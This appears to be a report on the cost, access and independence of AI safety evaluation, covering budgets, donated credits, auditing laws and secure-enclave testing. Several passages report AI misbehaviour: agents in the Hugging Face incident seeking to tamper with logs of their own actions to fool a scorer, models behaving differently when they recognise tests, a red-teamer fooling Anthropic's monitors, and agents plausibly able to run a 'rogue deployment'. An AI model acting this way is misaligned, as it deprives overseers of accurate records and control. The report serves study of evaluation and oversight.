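*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry by Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI for their six days on site. The inquiry used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

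In the furniture shop's test, labour cost more than a hundred times as much as the model, but here the credits were worth far more than the labour. Three people working eight hours a day for six days put in 144 hours, which would cost $8,640 at $60 an hour. Even at $300 an hour, their time on site would cost $43,200, about a ninth of the value of the credits. Much of the credit presumably paid for models to read the evidence, which included more than a thousand transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files.

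The inquiry concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators had to reconstruct message times, and their classifier for sorting the messages was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs. By comparison, METR has spent three weeks at a time testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

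A small team couldn't have paid for the credits. Donated credits alone wouldn't have been enough, because the inquiry also required OpenAI's unredacted transcripts and unusually high rate limits.

Relying on the company under investigation has drawbacks. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. Stan points out that the model used for the analysis came from the same family as one of the attackers. Such a model might overlook faults it shares, so the investigators' own reading of transcripts mattered out of proportion to its small share of the cost.

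### Days instead of weeks

Pre-release testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share a single connection to the model, and its rate limit, with other testers.

If every run of AISI's 71 tasks used its full 50 million tokens, five attempts at each task would take 17.75 billion tokens. If the connection allowed 2 million tokens a minute, one tester with sole use of it would need about six days. Four testers sharing it equally would each need about 25 days, so a tester with five days could finish only a fifth of the runs, even with a larger budget.

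Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these limits exist because access is voluntary. Companies choose whom to let in, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

Even a long testing period just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to become one of those evaluators, but the incident supports its point about timing, since one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI.

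Companies have begun to give some outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, although Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. These arrangements ease the limits on time and access for a few specialist organisations, but a charity or a two-person start-up still has to wait for the public release.

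### When a model recognises the test

The easiest way to make an agent test affordable is to make it artificial, with a few fake files, invented names and a short task. But a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Suppose it misbehaves at rate *h* in real use, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. The evaluator will observe a rate of

*h*(1 − *r*)

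If *h* is 4% and *r* is 75%, the test will show 1%. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 1%. The rule of three also gives an upper bound that is too low. After 300 trials without a failure, it puts the bound on the real rate at 1%, when it should be about 4%.

The evaluator could correct for this if they knew *r*, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. As described earlier, Anthropic used interpretability tools to find such cases before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, but outsiders can't run those tools on a closed model. Recognition can be common when a test has an obvious format. In Vohra and Ravikiran's bias audit, models shown four copies of one job application usually described the request as a fairness test when asked.

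In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. The sample included only agents that had used the message board, and many of those had mistakenly received impossible tasks, so the 20% isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat in general.

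These agents recognized that they were being scored and behaved worse in pursuit of a good score. An artificial test can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide one, and the evaluator may not know which has happened. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar uncertainty about the alignment benchmarks that companies publish, where it is hard to tell whether a good score reflects a safer model or training to do well on the benchmark.

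Most of the cost of making a test realistic is labour. The furniture shop's fake database and tools took 12 hours to build, at a cost of $720. An agent that can search files, email and a company network will find many more signs that something is fake, such as an inbox with only three messages. If one person spent four weeks building a convincing imitation company, the labour would cost $9,600 at the same rate, and somebody would have to rebuild parts of it whenever models learned to recognise it. The internet is the most realistic environment, but a test that uses it is no longer isolated, so the agent could harm outsiders.

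Small organisations have an advantage here when they test their own products. The housing charity can give its chatbot the real instructions, the real tools running on a test copy of its records, and questions adapted from tenants' messages with personal details removed. A laboratory testing how a model would behave inside thousands of different organisations has to imitate their instructions, tools and questions.

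### Waiting for prices to fall

Some of these tests will become affordable. Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though Cottier doesn't assume that such falls will continue.

Suppose a test requires $400,000 of model use and a small team has $4,000. The price would have to fall a hundredfold before the team could run the test. At the slower rate, the price would fall to about $44,000 after one year and $4,900 after two, and the team would wait about 25 months. At the faster rate, the team would wait about eight months. If the developer releases the model soon after the test first becomes possible, the public will have been using the model for most of that time.

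The team would probably also be testing a different model. The price of a given ability falls largely because newer, cheaper models reach the same level, while the original may cost almost as much to use as before. Testing a cheaper model can show that the ability has become widely available, but not whether the original model would have misused it.

A criminal can afford to try an attack sooner than an evaluator can afford to measure how often it works. If a $400,000 test consists of 1,000 runs, each run costs $400, and the criminal may need only one success. The evaluator has to pay for all 1,000 runs.

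Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the other costs. If the same test needs another $100,000 for experts and security, a hundredfold fall in token prices cuts the total less than fivefold, from $500,000 to $104,000. The newest models will still be expensive to test, because the cost of reaching the best available performance keeps rising, according to *The Price of Progress*, which METR quotes. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

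A late test can still be useful for a product built on an older model, or for an open-weight model that people will keep using for years. A team may also be able to predict the result of an expensive test from a cheaper one, which AISI is trying to do. Suppose an agent's success rate is 10% at 2.5 million tokens, 15% at 5 million and 20% at 10 million. If each further doubling also adds 5 points, the rate at 50 million will be about 32%, and the team can forecast this for roughly a fifth of the cost of the full runs. The forecast will be too high if the agent stops improving at 15 million tokens, and too low if several tasks become solvable only at 40 million.

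## Do costs concentrate safety capability in a few organisations?

If thorough evaluation of the newest models costs millions of dollars a year, as Cottier estimates, most universities and charities can't pay for it. To judge a model's safety, an organisation also needs skilled staff, computing, access to the model and the developer's records, and enough authority that others believe its findings.

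Few organisations have all of these. A company that builds a leading model has plenty of each except authority, because it is evaluating its own model. A respected university group may have skilled staff and a good reputation but no way to test a model before its release.

### Money and staff

The UK's AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $89 million, and has more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *About* page. In October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. DSIT, the department that runs AISI, had planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030. If AISI spends the extra money over those four years, its funding will average £90 million a year.

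The US government's equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put CAISI's funding at $11 million. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) gives $10 million, and IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to have more money, gives an operating budget of $15 million. AISI has at least five times as much on any of these figures.

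Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). NIST has asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, but that increase is far from certain because the House of Representatives' draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%.

METR now has more committed funding than CAISI. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. They may pay this over several years, so it isn't an annual budget. The total is nearly five times what METR was seeking the year before, when its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

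| Organisation | Money | Staff, computing and access |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff; priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion; tests models before release |
| CAISI | About $11 million in 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | The US government's main centre for testing advanced AI |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | 25 technical staff listed, besides its leaders; has tested internal models at four companies |

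The table doesn't show the full range of spending because it has no comparable figures for the leading companies, the EU AI Office or a typical university group, but individual projects give some idea of it. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in resources to a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is three times AISI's annual funding and twice what the government is investing in the laboratory. The first round of agent tests for Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, which AISI's annual funding would cover more than 2,000 times.

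### How far cost explains the gap

The article on evaluation costs published by Hugging Face makes the fullest case that cost concentrates the ability to evaluate AI. Agent tests are expensive, and a credible comparison needs several runs of each. A study that ran six models three times each on PaperBench would need 18 runs at about $9,500 each, or about $171,000 in total. Universities don't usually set aside research computing money for evaluation. Companies can afford repeated runs, so the only reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks may come from the firms whose models are being tested.

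A company also pays less than an outsider to run the same test on its own model, because it pays only for the computing while everyone else pays the list price.

The article also gives evidence of an older divide between industry and universities in computing and staff. Industry's models were 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021, and about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. These figures are several years old and concern training and careers, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluation, but they suggest that universities would find it hard to hire evaluators even if somebody paid for the tokens.

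The argument is convincing for universities and journalists but less so for government institutes, which the article also describes as running out of money before they reach technical limits. The $171,000 study would cost less than one day of AISI's funding and about six days of CAISI's, so either institute could pay for it, although CAISI couldn't afford many such studies.

### How far access explains it

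Outsiders usually need the company's permission to test a model before its release. The company also decides how long they can test it, so more funding wouldn't give them more time.

METR's history supports this. In an older post about its role as an auditor, METR said the amount of auditing it did would depend partly on whether companies wanted to work with it and whether governments preferred to do the audits themselves. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies gave it private information about how they used these models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

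METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. An outside group couldn't have reached either conclusion by buying tokens, because access to the internal models and the companies' private records wasn't for sale to the public.

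The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face also had limits that more money would not have removed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope that left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training.

However, access and money are hard to separate. A company is more likely to trust an evaluator with good security and experienced staff, both of which are expensive. Donors are more likely to support an evaluator that companies already let in. A small group that lacks one may therefore struggle to get the other.

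### Signs that capability is spreading

Some evaluation work has become much easier for outsiders. A team can download Inspect, Petri or garak for free and study open-weight models without needing permission. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

Small groups have also produced useful results. Three researchers made the broadest independent comparison of guard models, and 155 students found that few New York employers had published bias audits. Neither project required access to an unreleased model.

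This is good evidence that product testing has spread, but it is less relevant to the most capable agents. Hawk can run thousands of tests at once, but only for someone who can pay for them. Most of the free tools also come from a few large organisations, such as AISI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft. Anyone can use or change these tools, but their makers chose which problems they were first designed to find.

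### Telling the explanations apart

It would help to measure concentration directly. One measure, borrowed from economics, is the effective number of evaluators:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

Each *s* is one organisation's share of the credible outside tests published in a year. Suppose one organisation publishes 40 of 100 tests, another publishes 30, and 30 others publish one each. The squared shares add up to 0.253, so *N* is about 4. Although 32 organisations are active, the field is about as concentrated as if four shared the work equally.

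If cost is the main obstacle, *N* should rise for tests of released agents as token prices fall. If access is the main obstacle, *N* should stay low for tests before release even if token prices fall, and rise when companies or laws give more people access. If capability is already spreading, *N* should be rising now, and outsiders should be finding a growing share of serious failures before developers or their regular evaluators do.

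A funder could test the cost explanation by inviting 40 qualified university groups to apply for $20,000 each in API credits, giving the credits to 20 of them at random, and comparing what the two sets of groups published over the next year. The credits would cost $400,000, about as much as those used in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. If the groups with credits published no more than the others, they were probably short of staff or access rather than money.

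The evidence so far suggests that cost and access limit different kinds of tests. Testing a product is cheap, and many groups do it. Cost is the main barrier to repeatedly testing released agents on long tasks, while access is the main barrier to studying unreleased models and companies' internal records. Organisations with access still need money to use it well.

### Donated credits

Many independent evaluators depend on gifts from the companies they evaluate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. It does accept API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reports on its *Financial Transparency* page that it received $120,000 worth of access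 to OpenAI products.

AVERI's distinction between credits and cash is partly reasonable. Credits can't pay an evaluator's salary, and nobody can test a closed model without using the company's service. Taking credits from six companies also makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company. But an evaluator that would otherwise have to raise $400,000 has as much reason to fear losing credits as losing cash. Credits that come with high rate limits no outsider can buy may matter more than the same amount in cash from another donor.

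Evaluators who use a company's ordinary service also send it their questions in readable form. The company could then learn what the test contains, and a later model could be trained on it.

A donor can pay for computing instead. Coefficient Giving gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 for this purpose in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. That would have covered the credits for the Hugging Face inquiry, with $200,000 left over. But the same donor gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million in October, so the group has reduced its dependence on AI companies by relying more on one foundation.

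Full independence is probably too expensive for most evaluators. A more realistic standard is to disclose the value of all donated credits, refuse any condition that lets the donor block publication, and keep enough cash to finish a study if the credits stop.

### Evaluators inside companies and METR's critics

Working inside a company gives an evaluator better evidence and a closer relationship with the people under scrutiny. During METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, its researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Working inside the company didn't stop METR from publishing this criticism, though it added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Outsiders still can't tell how often companies turn down evaluators they expect to be harsher.

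*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes doubts about METR in particular. Critics object to some of its people's links to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and to personal ties with AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

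METR replies that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people from leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. METR says on its website that it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It acknowledges using "significant free tokens" and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't resolve.

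These are better safeguards than many auditors have, and the reply about timing answers the charge that an investigator's spouse was on the board during the inquiry. But it doesn't settle who at METR should work on future investigations of OpenAI, and METR has enough staff to give that work to someone else.

The two criticisms also imply opposite biases. Ties to a company could make an evaluator overlook danger, while a long-standing concern about catastrophe could make it overestimate the danger. Readers can't assume that these possible biases cancel out. The best protection is for METR to publish its evidence and for another group to check it.

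Finding a separate group may be difficult. AISI partners with METR and donates to it, and METR advises the EU AI Office under a paid contract. If all three reached the same conclusion about a model, a government might think it had three independent opinions when they rested partly on the same methods and people, a kind of concentration that budgets don't show.

Some officials would prefer different evaluators. Curi reports that some people in the White House and at AI companies consider the existing safety groups too close to the developers. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Bringing in such firms would add evaluators without ties to the AI safety community, but they would need the same access as the existing groups and would also have to satisfy their own clients.

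### Whether new rules widen the field

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. Stan reported before the signing that the bill required the state to certify such organisations by January 2028.

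California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines this as an assessment of controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. By that definition, a university group could still publish its own tests of a chatbot without registering.

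Certification could allow more organisations to work as evaluators by giving little-known ones an official status that doesn't depend on an AI company's invitation. But if it is expensive, it could exclude small evaluators. If certification, insurance and paperwork cost $50,000 a year, they would take 1% of the income of an evaluator that earns $5 million, but 25% for one that earns $200,000. California could reduce this problem by charging fees in proportion to income and certifying small groups for particular kinds of test.

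The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them. The association has an interest in lighter regulation, but evaluators that had to register separately in several states would need more lawyers, which would be hardest for small organisations.

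At the national level, companies have made promises instead. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

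The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, which gave the companies four weeks. An evaluator can't build a team, secure its systems and negotiate a contract in that time, so the companies will probably choose firms they already know. The accord may increase spending on audits without adding many new auditors. An auditor that a company selects and can replace is also less independent than one appointed by somebody else.

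Secrecy can also reduce the number of developers. In August, leading companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the text was not made public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy. A small developer can't estimate what a review will cost without knowing what it involves.

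Illinois has gone further than the White House. From January 2028, its SB 315 will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. This will give auditors a steady market and spare small developers the cost.

The EU has created a scientific panel to advise its AI Office and warn it about serious risks from general-purpose models. The EU appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026, according to Stan. The panel does more to spread authority than to spread the capacity to test models. If each expert gave it 20 days a year, their combined time would equal five or six full-time staff, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI. The panel's warnings could be very influential, but the experts will still need others to run the tests.

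### Pooled funding and public computing

Brundage has suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. An independent body would choose the evaluator and set the scope, so that the evaluator wouldn't lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning of what can happen when auditors gradually come to depend on the companies they check.

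Such a fund could raise a lot of money without burdening small developers. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would collect $500,000 from a company with revenue of $500 million, the Illinois threshold, and $50 million from one with $50 billion. The second payment alone would be more than four times CAISI's budget.

A voluntary fund would be weak, because its largest contributors could threaten to leave after an unwelcome report. A compulsory fund would require a law. In either case, the companies would try to influence who ran the fund, and the people running it might keep choosing the same few evaluators. Reserving part of the money for new groups would help, though some of the work would then come from less experienced evaluators.

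Public computing is simpler to organise. A million hours on H100 chips would cost $3.85 million at the rate used earlier. A complete pass of RE-Bench, METR's test of how well agents do AI research, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, so a million hours would cover nearly 3,000 passes even at the upper figure. A shared facility would also suit interpretability research on open-weight models.

A publicly funded computer can't run Claude or GPT-6 unless their developers share the parameters. Governments could give researchers vouchers for API credits instead, but public money would then go to the companies being tested. A government that buys credits in bulk should at least demand a discount and a promise that the company won't cut off researchers for publishing unfavourable results.

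### Guaranteed access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. This could help small groups a great deal, depending on who counts as qualified. If a company decides who is qualified, it can keep choosing the same evaluators.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. More users mean more chances for a thief to steal a key, and an unreleased model may contain valuable secrets. AVERI and Google tested one way round this in the summer of 2026. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read:

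1. Google and AVERI agreed on the code that would run inside the enclave.
2. The hardware produced a signed report confirming that it was running that code.
3. Google sent in the encrypted parameters of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, and AVERI sent in its encrypted questions.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

The method was meant to keep Google from seeing the questions and AVERI from seeing the parameters. It added less than 5% to the computation. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which are difficult for a small group to afford. Standard contracts and already reviewed code would lower that cost for later users.

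The pilot had weaknesses. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it couldn't inspect all of Google's code and Google's services signed and verified the hardware's report. The model fitted on one H100, whereas leading models need many chips. Neither party published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe the model was.

Guaranteed access should therefore vary with the danger. For released models, a university group mostly needs high rate limits, notice before a version is withdrawn, and protection from losing its account for red teaming. For internal models, it is reasonable to require stricter security and to expect a public explanation when a company turns away a qualified evaluator.

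### Requirements that match the risk

A housing charity shouldn't have to pay for an audit suited to a developer of the most advanced models. A $100,000 audit would be a trivial expense for a company with revenue of $500 million but ruinous for a charity with an income of $300,000.

Revenue is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A start-up with no revenue could release a model that helps people attack computer networks, while a large company might sell only harmless translation software. Model size has similar faults. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, objecting that it based strict standards on a model's size without properly considering whether people used it in high-risk settings.

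OpenAI wants national requirements based on capability. Capability is closer to the real concern, but a regulator can't know a model's capability until somebody has tested it. A cheap first test could identify which models need an expensive one, as in a monitoring cascade. The threshold for further testing would need to be low, because a test with a small token budget can miss a dangerous ability.

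Safety requirements for a product should depend on how much a failure would harm the person affected. Even if a charity is small, a tenant who follows bad advice from its chatbot could lose their home. It would be fair to require the charity to test the chatbot's advice about eviction and keep the results, which would take a few days of staff time, without requiring it to hire an auditor.

### Countries and languages with little evaluation capacity

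AISI and CAISI serve two wealthy English-speaking countries. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Many will have to borrow evaluators from abroad or rely on tests written for other languages, laws and customs. Safety tools can fail in other languages, as the hosted filter did when it missed nearly everything in Chinese and Tamil.

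These countries don't need to repeat AISI's expensive tests of what a model can do, because findings about capabilities apply across countries better than findings about behaviour. A country with little money should spend it on testing how models refuse, advise and discriminate in its own languages.

Such tests are affordable. At the furniture shop's rate, writing 500 questions takes 40 hours and reading the answers takes another eight. Doing this in 20 languages would cost about $58,000 in labour at $60 an hour, and less where wages are lower. Model fees would add about $260, or $1,300 if every language used five times as many tokens as English.

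Finding people who know both the language and the subject is harder, and so is getting a company to act on what they find. Singapore has managed some of this. Its AI Safety Institute worked with Google on a second test of the secure-enclave method, using its own private questions to look for harmful content that mattered in Singapore. A poorer country with a smaller market has less influence, and a company might withdraw a product there instead of paying to fix it.

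Neighbouring countries could reduce that risk by testing together. Governments that share a language could pay for one set of private test questions and negotiate access as one large market. They would have to agree on what counts as harmful, which could be difficult for religion or politics, but they could begin with medical advice, fraud and self-harm.
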